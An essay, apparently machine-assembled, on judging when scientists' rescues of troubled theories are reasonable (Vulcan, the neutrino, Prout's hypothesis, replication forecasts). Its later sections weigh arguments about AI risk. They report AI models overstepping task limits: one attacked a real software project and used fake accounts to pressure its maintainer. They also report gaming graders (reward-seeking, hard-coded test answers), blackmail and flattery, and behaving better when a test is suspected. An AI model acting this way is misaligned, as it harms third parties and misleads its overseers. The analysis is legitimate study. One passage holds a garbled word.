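Lakatos also proposed a way to test philosophies of science against history, which Schindler defends. Each philosophy makes some of scientists' past choices look rational and leaves the rest to be explained by psychology or politics. By this test, the best philosophy makes the most choices look rational, perhaps after giving more weight to the important ones. Popper's early rules made astronomers look irrational for keeping Newton's theory despite Mercury's anomalous orbit, while Lakatos's did not, so Lakatos's philosophy does better on that case.

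This test favours permissive philosophies. A rule that allowed scientists to do anything would count every choice in history as rational and get a perfect score. The test also can't show whether scientists who followed a philosophy would have backed more of the rescues that succeeded, because it measures only whether the philosophy agrees with what scientists did.

Lakatos went further and counted Mercury as a new success for his philosophy, comparable to a scientific theory's successful prediction. Schindler doubts it was new, since Lakatos was fitting his account to behaviour he already knew about. Worrall's rule against using the same fact twice also applies to philosophers, so a case that helped someone form a view of science is weak support for that view.

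Only some claims depend on the number of cases. A single counterexample such as Vulcan refutes the claim that every testable rescue is true, and a conclusion that follows from the mathematics of an orbit needs no further cases. But Worrall's claim that badly degenerating programmes do not recover, and Stanford's that scientists regularly overlook serious alternatives, are about how often things happen. Schindler says that philosophers usually claim only that a pattern is common, not universal. Cases that became famous because they fit a pattern cannot establish even this weaker claim.

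### Choosing cases before knowing how they ended

The psychologist Paul Meehl proposed in 1992 studying the history of science statistically. Researchers would draw a random sample of episodes, rate the theories on features such as simplicity and successful predictions, and check which features correlated with long-term success.

Researchers could list every rescue proposed in a physics journal in, say, 1930. One group would read only what scientists had published by then and record which warning signs each rescue showed. A second group, working separately, would find out what became of each rescue. Suppose 75 per cent of rescues with a certain sign fail, compared with 45 per cent of those without it. Researchers would need about 80 cases, half with the sign, to have a good chance of detecting that difference.

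Any physicist would recognise Pauli's neutrino, so the readers should come from other fields or see mainly obscure cases. Some rescues were never published, and laboratory notebooks would be a better source for those than journals. Other rescues would still have no clear outcome. The researchers should report these separately, because leaving them out would bring back part of the selection problem.

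Historians working on a single case can also partly protect themselves from hindsight bias. Warning people about it has little effect, according to Fischhoff's review, but helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might work. His earlier essay recommends arguing that the case could have ended differently and looking for diaries and other documents from before the outcome. The biographer Douglas Freeman tried not to learn about later events while he wrote about each period of Robert E. Lee's life, although Fischhoff points out that Freeman almost certainly knew Lee had surrendered at Appomattox.

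### Judgements that scientists recorded in advance

Hindsight cannot affect a forecast written down before the result is known. Philosophers have left few such forecasts, although Urbach's 1974 verdict on IQ research comes close to being one. Scientists have made many more, predicting whether published experiments would replicate.

In 2015 Anna Dreber and colleagues reported on markets in which researchers traded contracts that paid out only if a particular psychology study replicated. The price of a contract was the market's estimate of the probability of replication. Of the 41 studies with results, 16 replicated. If a price above 50 per cent counts as a prediction of replication, the market predictions were correct for 29 studies, or 71 per cent. The same researchers' answers to a survey before trading were correct 58 per cent of the time. Predicting that every study would fail would have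 been correct 61 per cent of the time, but few people expected so many failures. The average market price was about 55 per cent.

Prediction markets did better in 2018, when Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social science experiments from the journals *Nature* and *Science*. The markets were right in 18 cases. Thirteen of the experiments replicated, so always predicting success would have been right in 13. When Michael Gordon and colleagues pooled four such projects in 2021, the markets had been right for 73 per cent of 103 findings. Guessing would be very unlikely to do so well over that many cases.

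Felix Holzmeister and colleagues (2025) chose their studies by a fixed rule, much as a fair test of rescues would require. They took 41 online experiments that one journal published between 2015 and 2018, and 162 social scientists traded on whether each would replicate. The traders knew that the team would repeat the 12 experiments with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two picked at random. Ten of the top 12 replicated, compared with four of the bottom 12.

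These results support a modest version of Duhem's view. Researchers can often predict from a published paper whether its claim will replicate, even though nobody has given them a rule for doing so. Judging a rescue also means predicting how a claim will do in later tests, but it is harder. A replication usually has a result within a year or two and an agreed definition of success, whereas physicists took 26 years to detect the neutrino. People forecasting replications have seen many similar studies and can use simple clues, such as a small sample or a result that barely reached statistical significance. They also don't need to consider theories that nobody has thought of, because they are predicting what one procedure will show, not why.

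When a replication fails, the original researchers may try to rescue their finding by saying that the replication left out something important. Charles Ebersole and colleagues tested ten such cases in a 2020 project called Many Labs 5. The original researchers had objected to the repl的designs before anyone collected data, and only one of the ten replications had then succeeded. Ebersole's team revised the designs with help from expert reviewers and ran both versions in several laboratories. The revised designs produced effects about as small as the unrevised ones, with a typical correlation of 0.05, compared with 0.37 in the original studies. Blaming the design was a reasonable and testable rescue, but it mostly failed. Ten psychology experiments cannot show how often rescues fail in other sciences, but the team chose these cases before anyone knew the new results.

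## Which warning signs were visible, and how often they mislead

People who forecast replications can look for simple clues, such as a small sample. The philosophers' theories suggest similar clues for judging rescues, and much of their disagreement comes down to whether any clue is reliable enough to act on before anyone knows the outcome. Five are worth testing:

- **No definite test.** Nobody has said what observation would count against the rescue. For Popper this is the most serious fault.
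- **Retreat.** Tests fail, and defenders change the hypothesis so that the next test is harder or impossible. Lakatos would call a long run of such changes degenerating.
- **New conflicts.** The repair removes one anomaly but disagrees with other observations.
- **Competing repairs.** Scientists propose more and more incompatible repairs, as Kuhn thought they do in a crisis.
- **An independent rival.** Another theory explains the anomaly without any adjustment to fit it. Dorling's formulas give this great weight.

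### When the signs appeared for Vulcan

Le Verrier noticed in 1859 that an unseen planet would conflict with other observations. A planet about halfway between Mercury and the Sun would have needed roughly Mercury's mass, and PBS's *The Ninth Planet That Wasn't* quotes his view that so large a planet was unlikely to escape notice during a total eclipse. Astronomers took longer to find conflicts for other kinds of unseen matter. They pointed one out for inner rings only in the mid-1890s, and had found no clear one for Seeliger's dust as late as 1914.

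The planet had a definite test from the start. *A special centennial* (Sheehan and Misch, 2016) reports that Hervé Faye, the secretary of the Paris Academy of Sciences, suggested looking for it during a total eclipse, and that one was due in Spain in July 1860. Someone worried only about untestable rescues would have had no objection to the planet, but should have worried about Le Verrier's alternative, a swarm of small bodies, because nobody had said how thorough a search would have to be before astronomers gave up on the swarm.

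The retreat is harder to date. Observers saw no planet at the eclipses of 1860, 1868 and 1869, or when Le Verrier told them to watch for a transit in March 1877. These failures counted against the planet, but Le Verrier was not retreating when he named a date on which he could be proved wrong. After searching during the eclipse of 1883, the American astronomer Edward Holden considered Vulcan's non-existence "definitely settled". Later proposals relied on matter too thin or too close to the Sun to photograph. The retreat was clear by 1907, when Seeliger published his dust calculations, although a strict critic could date it to 1859, when Le Verrier turned from a planet to a swarm.

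In 1895 Newcomb examined five competing repairs in a single chapter, and at most one of them could be the whole explanation. An astronomer who was certain that one of the five was the whole explanation, but had no reason to prefer any, should have given each a 20 per cent chance. She would have had good reason to doubt each repair, but not to think that all five were wrong.

The most convincing sign, an independent rival theory, appeared only with Einstein's calculation of November 1915, 56 years after Le Verrier announced the anomaly. It was hardly a warning, because general relativity had already supplied the right answer.

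### Pauli's undetectable particle

The same signs would have misled physicists about the neutrino. Pauli proposed it on 4 December 1930 in a letter to a meeting of nuclear physicists, calling it "a desperate remedy" (as translated in Double Chooz's *Pauli*). He did not dare publish the idea before consulting experimenters, according to the physics magazine Symmetry, and Science Focus reports that he bet a case of champagne that nobody would ever detect the particle. In 1934 the physicists Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls estimated that a neutrino would usually cross many light years of water without hitting anything.

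Anyone who rejected rescues without a practical test would have rejected Pauli's neutrino in 1930. Within four years physicists had an indirect test, the upper limit on the energies of electrons in beta decay. To detect the particle itself they needed a nuclear reactor, which sends trillions of neutrinos a second through every square centimetre of a nearby detector, so that a few hit something. On 14 June 1956 Frederick Reines and Clyde Cowan told Pauli by telegram that they had detected neutrinos.

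The neutrino was still a much better hypothesis than Velikovsky's collective amnesia. Physicists could describe it precisely enough to calculate what detecting it would require, even though they had no way to detect it at the time. A more careful critic would therefore ask whether anyone can specify a test, even one that nobody can carry out yet. This version of the warning sign would not have counted against the neutrino, but it is easy to think of once we know that the neutrino was eventually detected.

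A feature that seemed to favour the neutrino was misleading too. Pauli wanted his particle to explain both beta decay and the spin of the nitrogen nucleus, which, as IceCube's *1931* describes, did not match the accepted model of the nucleus. A particle that removed two anomalies looked more believable than one invented for a single purpose. But the neutron, a much heavier particle that James Chadwick discovered in 1932, turned out to solve the nitrogen problem, and Pauli's particle explained only beta decay.

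### Prout's whole numbers

Prout proposed in 1815 that atomic weights are whole multiples of hydrogen's, which suggested that all the elements might be made of a single substance. Chlorine, at about 35.5, became the obvious anomaly. Jean Stas's *Researches on the Mutual Relations of Atomic Weights* describes how chemists responded by making the unit smaller. Jean Charles de Marignac suggested half of hydrogen's weight in 1843, and Jean-Baptiste Dumas allowed quarters in the late 1850s.

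Stas, a Belgian chemist, began his measurements with "an almost absolute confidence" in Prout's law, but by 1860 he had concluded that it was a "pure illusion". His evidence was strong. He had compared pairs of substances in 12 series of experiments, and each time his average differed from Prout's value by at least about twice the full spread of his measurements.

Marignac's reply, in *Researches on the Mutual Relations of Atomic Weights by J. S. Stas*, shows three of the warning signs. He offered several repairs, such as that many compounds might always contain a slight excess of one element, or that solids might hold a little gas when chemists weigh them. The first suggestion conflicted with the principle that a compound has a fixed composition, which Stas said nearly a century of analysis had supported. Marignac also pointed out that all matter could still be made of one substance if the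 unit were a hundredth or a thousandth of hydrogen's weight.

No experiment could have tested that weaker claim. If the unit is 0.01, every possible weight lies within 0.005 of a multiple of it. Stas's two best figures for silver, 107.943 and 107.924, differed by 0.019, so he could not have told whether silver's weight was a multiple of 0.01.

Yet Marignac also saw evidence for Prout in Stas's nine values, which were on average only 0.056 from the nearest half unit. He thought this too close to be an accident. Random weights would be 0.125 away on average. This was real evidence, though weaker than it looks, because Stas had chosen elements that chemists already thought obeyed the law. By reducing the unit to Dumas's quarter, chemists removed the anomaly but also lost most of their reason to believe in a unit at all. Stas's values were on average about 0.055 from the nearest quarter, hardly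 closer than the 0.0625 expected for random weights.

In 1886 the English chemist William Crookes suggested that some atomic weights were only averages. He was right, but his theories about how to separate the different atoms were wrong. According to Lakatos, the mistaken auxiliary hypothesis was that chemical methods can separate any two pure elements. Maxwell had relied on a similar belief in 1871, when he argued that if hydrogen had heavier and lighter molecules, someone would have been able to separate them.

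The answer came from physics, when Aston (1919) reported that chlorine consists of at least two isotopes, atoms of the same element with different weights. *Isotopes and Atomic Weights* gives those weights as 35 and 37. A mixture with 77 per cent of the lighter atoms and 23 per cent of the heavier ones has an average weight of 35.46, the figure Stas had measured.

Even a single isotope does not weigh an exact multiple of hydrogen, because a nucleus weighs slightly less than its separate parts. Marignac had suggested that a group of primordial atoms might not weigh exactly the sum of its members, but he attached no importance to the idea.

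Lakatos is too generous to Prout's programme when he concludes that there was "never any reason to eliminate" it. A chemist in 1860 had excellent reasons to reject the smaller units, which were a mistake. She had much less reason to follow Stas in rejecting any simple relation between the elements' weights, since the near-whole numbers still needed an explanation.

### Correct alarms, false alarms and misses

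The table applies the five signs to these cases and to Neptune. Each line of rescue gets one overall verdict. Prout's counts as a success because the general idea survived, although most of the repairs did not. A miss is a failed rescue that lacked the sign.

| Sign | Unseen matter near Mercury (failed) | Neptune (succeeded) | Neutrino (succeeded) | Prout's whole numbers (largely succeeded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
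| No definite test | Correct alarm for the swarm, 1859; miss for the planet | No alarm | False alarm, 1930 | No alarm |
| Retreat | Correct alarm, by 1907 | No alarm | No alarm | False alarm, 1843–1860 |
| New conflicts | Correct alarm for the planet, 1859, and for inner rings, mid-1890s; miss for the dust | No alarm | No alarm | False alarm, 1860 |
| Competing repairs | Correct alarm, by 1895 | False alarm, before 1846 | No alarm | False alarm, 1860 |
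| An independent rival | Correct alarm, 1915 | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |

The existence of competing repairs was the least reliable warning sign, giving false alarms for two of the three successes. Before astronomers found Neptune, they had considered at least as many explanations for Uranus's motion as Newcomb later did for Mercury's. New conflicts gave the earliest warning about the proposed planet Vulcan but none about the dust hypothesis, the best of the failed explanations.

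The independent rival was the only sign that produced no false alarms, but three successes are too few to show that it never does. A sign that appears in half of all successful rescues still has a 1 in 8 chance of being absent from any three. The table has only one failed line of rescue, so it is even weaker evidence of how often each sign misses a failure. The neutrino and Prout's hypothesis were chosen because they looked bad and turned out well, which makes false alarms seem more common than they probably are. Some entries are also debatable, such as the date of the retreat over Mercury.

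Even this small sample shows that none of the first four signs proves a rescue will fail, because each appeared in at least one rescue that succeeded. The signs could still be useful evidence. Suppose a sign appears in 80 per cent of failed rescues and 30 per cent of successful ones, and a scientist gives a rescue a 60 per cent chance of being right. Seeing the sign should lower her estimate to 36 per cent. A second sign that is equally informative and independent of the first would lower it to 17 per cent, and a third to 7 per cent.

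Warning signs in real cases are seldom independent of each other. The failed searches for a planet inside Mercury's orbit led astronomers to propose matter that was harder to see, and also encouraged them to propose more competing repairs. A critic who treated these two signs as separate evidence would have counted some of the same failures twice.

### Giving up too early and holding on too long

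Whether 17 per cent is low enough to give up depends on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let p be the chance that the rescue is right, A the cost of abandoning it if it is right, and K the cost of keeping it if it is wrong. Abandoning it has the lower expected cost when

pA < (1 − p)K, or equivalently p < K / (A + K).

The next table uses the same invented signs and the same starting chance of 60 per cent.

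| Cost of abandoning a correct rescue | Abandon it when its chance is below | Independent signs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nine times the cost of keeping a false one | 10% | Three |
| The same as the cost of keeping a false one | 50% | One |
| One ninth of the cost of keeping a false one | 90% | None |

The last row is unlike most cases in the history of astronomy. Suppose that several patients die in a drug trial and the company blames a contaminated batch. If that explanation is wrong, continuing the trial may lead to more deaths, but stopping it would delay a useful drug if the batch was at fault. If the deaths would be nine times as bad as the delay, the company should stop unless it is at least 90 per cent sure that the batch was to blame. Being 60 per cent sure is not enough, even if the explanation shows no warning signs.

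People who held on to Vulcan lost much less. James Watson, who thought he had seen the planet in 1878, spent several thousand dollars of his own money on an underground telescope meant to find it in daylight. He died in 1880 before the telescope was ready, and his successor, Holden, finished it. Sheehan and Misch report that nobody ever saw a star through it. In 1905 the Lick Observatory sent parties to Labrador, Spain and Egypt with cameras built for the search, but cloud and dust spoiled the results.

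Some of this effort was useful anyway. The observatory later rebuilt one of the cameras to test Einstein's prediction that the Sun bends starlight. Lakatos argues that the attempt to purify the elements would have been worthwhile even if Prout's idea had been baseless. Such by-products reduce K, the loss from keeping a false rescue, so it is reasonable to continue with a lower chance of success.

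The loss from giving up on a theory too early is harder to estimate, because the missed discoveries are unknown. Lakatos thought that hasty refutation had slowed science to an "incredible" degree, and gave the nineteenth-century opposition to atomic theory as an example, but he did not try to measure the loss. It may have been small in Prout's case, since Lakatos says that the solution came as a side-result of a distant research programme, and decades more of chemical purification would probably not have found it. But he also suggests that Prout's followers could have tried separating the elements with powerful centrifuges. If that had worked, chemists who gave up in 1860 lost a good deal more.

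The resources needed to pursue an idea also change over time. Keeping the neutrino hypothesis took almost no resources in the 1930s, and physicists needed to pay for large detectors only once reactors had given them a realistic chance of detecting the particle. The search for Vulcan took up time during total eclipses, which last only a few minutes and which astronomers also needed for other work, so it became harder to justify as the chance of finding the planet fell. Holden advised in 1883 that future expeditions need not assign a telescope and an observer to the search. An astronomer who still gave Vulcan a 5 per cent chance could have accepted that advice and kept checking photographs that others had taken for different reasons.

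## Revised arguments about AI risk

The dispute over whether AI could cause a catastrophe is unresolved. Since the early 2000s, some researchers have argued that very capable AI systems could escape human control and kill everyone. They developed most of their arguments before language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, became the leading kind of AI. These models surprised people on both sides, and both sides have since revised parts of their case.

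### The case before language models

One of the two main parts of the older case was that human values are hard to specify. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagined a woman who asks a genie to move her mother away from the centre of a burning building. The genie can grant the wish by throwing the mother out. The woman also wants her mother alive and unhurt, but her wish omits this and countless other things she cares about.

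The other part was that capable systems will seek power. Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that money, computing power and influence help with almost any goal, and that a system can rarely reach its goal once it is switched off. A powerful system with a slightly wrong goal would therefore have reason to stop people from correcting it.

Many of these writers, but not all, pictured a programmer giving a system an exact goal. In a November 2016 essay, reprinted in Morgan S (2026), *Prosaic AI alignment*, the researcher Paul Christiano thought people might build AI with human-level general abilities without any fundamentally new ideas, and that they would not know how to make it safe. Not everyone in the field thought the classic arguments were strong enough. Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* describes Garfinkel as an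 Oxford researcher who wanted the field to grow but thought its arguments had faced too little scrutiny, given the millions of dollars and many careers that depended on them.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Researchers sorted 884 posts about AI risk from the year before the release and the year after, all from LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded. They separated "abstract" risks, such as a superintelligence that pursues the wrong goal, from "tangible" ones, such as criminals using a chatbot to write malware. The share of posts mainly about tangible risks rose from 28.5 to 39.5 per cent after the release. A smaller shift followed the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. Most authors wrote about both kinds of risk, so the forum had not split into two camps.

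The researchers' program classified posts by comparing them with sample sentences, and it agreed with human readers on 85 per cent of a test set of 40. But one of the sample sentences for tangible risk mentions ChatGPT, so a later post about superintelligence may have scored as more tangible just because it mentioned ChatGPT, which had not existed a year earlier. Even if the shift was as large as it seems, it was a change of subject, and starting to write about malware does not amount to revising an argument about superintelligence.

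### What GPT-4 showed about specifying values

Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that MIRI's writers should have become more optimistic after GPT-4. They had said it would be hard to write down a function that judges outcomes roughly as people do. GPT-4 gave sensible answers to ethical questions and usually did what its users meant, even when their words were imprecise. People could therefore ask such a model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as a rough version of the function.

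Barnett claimed neither that MIRI had expected AI to be unable to understand human values nor that GPT-4 cared about them. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleagues Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger replied that their argument had always been about what a system would pursue. In Soares's words, most of the problem was "pointing powerful cognition at anything at all". The table compares this reply with what they wrote earlier, using passages Barnett quotes.

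| Date | Text | On specifying what people want | On making a system pursue it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Yudkowsky's essay on wishes | A wish leaves out most of what the wisher values | Not discussed in the passage |
| 2013 | Bensinger's *The genie knows, but doesn't care* | Programmers will not fully understand human values when they write the goal | The system will keep the flawed goal even after it understands our values |
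| 2016 | Soares's paper on value learning | Safely extracting preferences from a model of a person would be "no easy task" | Not discussed in the passage |
| 2017 | MIRI's technical agenda | Writing out people's full intentions is "implausible if not impossible", but a system might learn them from data | A system that can work out the intended goals must also be built to pursue them |
| 2017 | A talk by Soares | The "first difficulty" is that the stated goal omits things people care about | Engineers must connect the system's choices to the goal correctly |

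The texts of 2013 and 2017 both distinguish understanding a goal from pursuing it, so MIRI did not invent the reply after GPT-4. But the same writers also treated specification as a serious difficulty, so Barnett is right that pursuit was not their only concern. He also points out that Bensinger's genie "doesn't care" in the sense that it follows its programmed goal too exactly and ignores what the programmer meant. People now use the phrase for a system that understands its instructions but does not care about them, which is a different failure.

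Yudkowsky and Bensinger were clearly wrong about how soon AI would handle language well. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised a remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Bensinger later acknowledged that neither of them had predicted such good language abilities so early, and that this had changed some of their views.

How much GPT-4 should have changed someone's view of the overall danger depends on what they believed before. Suppose a good outcome requires people both to specify their values and to make the system pursue them. Someone who gave the first a 30 per cent chance, and the second a 30 per cent chance if the first succeeded, would have put the chance of both at 9 per cent. If GPT-4 raised their first estimate to 80 per cent, the chance of both would rise to 24 per cent. Someone already 95 per cent sure that specification would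 succeed would have almost nothing to change. Earlier beliefs therefore matter, and statements from before GPT-4 are better evidence of them than anyone's memory.

There is a good objection to treating GPT-4's judgement as a solution even to the specification problem. Suppose a model wrongly approves one bad plan in 10,000. A person who shows it ten bad plans will probably see no mistakes, but a system that searches a million bad plans for ones the model approves will find about 100. Barnett replies that the early essays asked only for the judgements an ordinary person would make, and that a higher standard is unreasonable. He is right about the essay on wishes. But MIRI's 2017 agenda warned that a superintelligent system might find "clever, unintended ways" to reach its goals, so the concern about powerful search was not added later.

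### The charge that the theory cannot fail

Barnett later made a broader criticism with two colleagues at the AI company Mechanize. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The book argues that current training methods will give AI systems strange preferences that nobody can predict, and that sufficiently powerful systems will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

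Barnett and colleagues object that nobody can now test a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligence. They also say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models that would be easy to make friendly, and afterwards insisted that their theory had been compatible with such models all along. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares treat a chatbot's friendliness as weak evidence about its motives, because training rewarded it for sounding friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that the cookies a coworker brings to the office might likewise be poisoned, but that nobody should think so without specific evidence.

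The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people know a lot about why colleagues bring cookies, and most colleagues were never trained by someone who rewarded them for seeming generous. But it is fair to expect someone who says friendly behaviour is not reassuring to say what behaviour would be.

The critics also say that the theory would most naturally predict that people would catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, which rarely if ever happens. If the theory does predict this, it is testable, and the evidence so far counts against it. It can't also be unfalsifiable unless its defenders change it to remove the prediction. S.K., a forum writer who answered the essay point by point, offers such a change, arguing that no present system could survive without people, so none would gain by trying to destroy them. This is plausible, but the theory then predicts the same thing about present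 systems as the critics do, so the absence of plots supports neither side.

Yudkowsky and Soares list misbehaviour by existing models, including blackmail in a test scenario, cheating on coding tasks, extreme flattery, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this behaviour is distinctly human, so it supports a theory of "human drives" better than a theory of alien drives. S.K. cites GPT-4o's fixation on spirals as a drive that is hard to call human, and adds that human drives would not be reassuring, since people have committed genocide.

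The human-drives theory has much the same fault as the opposing theory. People flatter, cheat, blackmail and occasionally sacrifice themselves for strangers, so almost any behaviour can count as human once it has happened. To test the two theories against each other, both sides would have to name in advance a behaviour that one theory predicts and the other rules out.

### From understanding to pursuit

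By 2023, the emphasis had fully shifted from specifying values to making systems pursue them, although the idea was at least ten years older. This view implies that a model could correctly say that an action would hurt people and still take it. Nobody said when or how often this would happen, but an incident in July 2026 provided a test of the prediction.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 attempts, the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.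 UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

The institute then replayed the situation in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. This is close to what the revised argument predicts, since being able to identify the harm often did not stop the model from attacking.

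The case is an imperfect match because the model may have misunderstood the situation. In its written reasoning, it often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people were part of the simulation. But UK AISI found that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, which counts against a simple misunderstanding.

In 2023, Barnett predicted that near-future systems would not fail dramatically on tasks like the one in Soares's 2017 talk, where an enchanted broom told to fill a cauldron floods the room. A system that attacks a stranger's software to complete an exercise has failed in a similar way. Barnett's more modest claim, that models usually do what people intend, still holds, because Mythos 5 stayed within bounds in 34 of the 43 attempts.

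Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from the company's own testing and training. The search found four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, and no others of similar or worse severity. It did not cover the Mythos 5 incident. Such failures were extremely rare in the transcripts searched, but four in 481 million is not the chance that a model misbehaves when it can, because the search looked first for signs of internet access, and a model without such access could not have reached an outside system.

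### From programmed goals to seeking reward

Developers train language models, partly by reinforcement learning, instead of programming a goal into them. A grader scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. In 2022 the researcher Ajeya Cotra argued that a model could come to pursue whatever produces its reward instead of the task its developers intended. The specification problem therefore recurs in training. A model may fully understand a user's request but have learned to satisfy a grader that overlooks some of what the user wants.

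If the revised argument is right, a model's behaviour will depend on what it believes the grader rewards, and probably more so after more reinforcement learning. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, none of which had received safety training.

The researchers made two copies of each version. They trained one on invented articles and textbooks in which the grader prefers one style of computer code and the developer prefers another, and the second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. For a coding style f, they measured

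grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f and the developer does not) − (rate of f when the developer prefers f and the grader does not).

If the first copy uses the style 70 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that followed the developer would have a negative gap, and one that was influenced by neither would have a gap of about zero, even if the training documents had made it use the style more often.

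The gap tended to grow from the earlier to the later versions. It stayed near zero when the documents set two other authorities, such as users and developers, against each other. In another test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the job. The model's belief about what the grader rewarded affected whether it kept its promise much more in the late version than in the early one.

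Højmark and colleagues also checked their method on models whose tendencies they knew. An open model that another group had trained to cheat for reward had an average gap of 86 points on one coding feature, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second model, which had learned to cheat less thoroughly, changed much less.

This is better evidence for a revised argument than most attempts to reconcile Newton's theory with Mercury's orbit had, because the prediction came before the result and could have failed. It did fail when vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on the open model Olmo 3. The paper compared versions from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect.

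Suppose someone starts with even odds on the claim that reinforcement learning tends to produce reward-seeking. If she thinks the o3 result was 70 per cent likely if the claim is true and 20 per cent likely if it is false, her confidence in the claim should rise to 78 per cent. If she thinks the failure on Olmo 3 was 50 per cent likely if the claim is true and 80 per cent likely if it is false, her confidence should then fall to 69 per cent. A defender of the claim could say that Olmo 3 had too little reinforcement learning, or that its training was too uniform. Researchers could test this rescue by training Olmo 3 for longer or on more kinds of task.

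The critics can accommodate the o3 result too. Barnett and colleagues wrote that "you do get what you train for", and a model that learned to please the graders that trained it arguably fits that claim. They also listed the exploitation of flawed rewards among the more plausible risks. But they did not predict that the gap would grow with training. The result also fits poorly with the view of Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect the link between training and an AI's preferences to be neither simple nor predictable, because wanting reward would be a fairly simple link.

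Some researchers have since widened the claim. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward is only one of several similar things a model might care about. Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* uses "fitness-seeking" for motives centred on doing well in training and evaluations, and cites models that write the expected answers into their code to pass a test. The broader claim is easier to confirm and rules out less. It would be an improvement only if researchers could say how behaviour should differ from one motive to another.

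### A prediction about varied training

Two groups have recently used mathematics to explain why training spreads some traits and not others. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, arrived at the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form,

change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with success ÷ average success.

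Suppose 20 per cent of a model's answers flatter the user, and that flattering answers succeed 60 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent. If training makes answers more common in proportion to their success, the share that flatter rises to about 23 per cent after one round and 61 per cent after ten, even if nobody deliberately rewards flattery.

van der Weij and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published a similar framework on 3 December. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many kinds of task, and seeking reward is one of them. An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, had proposed the same hypothesis on the basis of a toy model.

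A simple example shows why this might be so. Suppose reward-seeking starts out a thousandth as common as a habit that suits one kind of task, and each round of training makes whatever succeeded 1.1 times as common. After 100 rounds on that one kind of task, both have grown by the same factor, so reward-seeking is still a thousandth as common. If the 100 rounds are instead split equally among ten kinds of task, the habit succeeds in only ten rounds while reward-seeking succeeds in all 100, and reward-seeking ends up about five times as common. This assumes that what a model learns about pleasing one grader carries over to the others, which may be false.

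Researchers could test the prediction now by giving copies of a model equal amounts of training on five, 50 and 500 kinds of task and measuring the grader gap for each. Someone who thinks varied training mainly teaches models what people really want should expect the gap to stay flat or shrink. If both sides wrote down their forecasts first, neither could later claim to have expected a result it hadn't forecast.

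### When good behaviour does not count

Another argument is that good behaviour in tests should count for less because a model may know it is being watched. This idea is older than ChatGPT, since Bostrom wrote in 2014 that a system might cooperate while it was weak and stop when it was strong. The argument has become much more important as models have learned to recognise tests, but it could easily become an excuse for ignoring every favourable result.

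Souly, Kirk and colleagues looked for signs that four leading models would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed case (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). When UK AISI replayed the Mythos 5 incident with newer Claude models, the models attacked less often and said more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks.

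Both explanations are reasonable. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods succeeded, including on new tests and in models up to 4.7 times larger. This supports Barnett and colleagues' view that developers can make AI safer by finding and fixing problems one version at a time. But all ten faults already had public tests, and the hardest faults to fix may be those that nobody has learned to measure.

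Test awareness is also a convenient explanation because it can account for opposite results. People can say that newer models behaved well because they suspected a test, and that Mythos 5 behaved badly because it thought its victims were simulated. The explanation can be proved wrong only if someone says beforehand which effect to expect. Researchers could use invented documents, as Højmark and colleagues did, to make one copy of a newer model believe that nobody is testing it and another believe that it is being tested. If the two copies attack equally rarely, better training is the more likely explanation for the good behavior. If the copy that believes it is not being tested attacks much more often, the newer models behaved well partly because they suspected a test.

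### Sceptics who changed their claims

People who doubt that AI is powerful or dangerous have made failed predictions too. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told an interviewer that a model trained only on text, however large, would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object resting on it. He thought no text explained this. By 2023 chatbots were answering such questions correctly.

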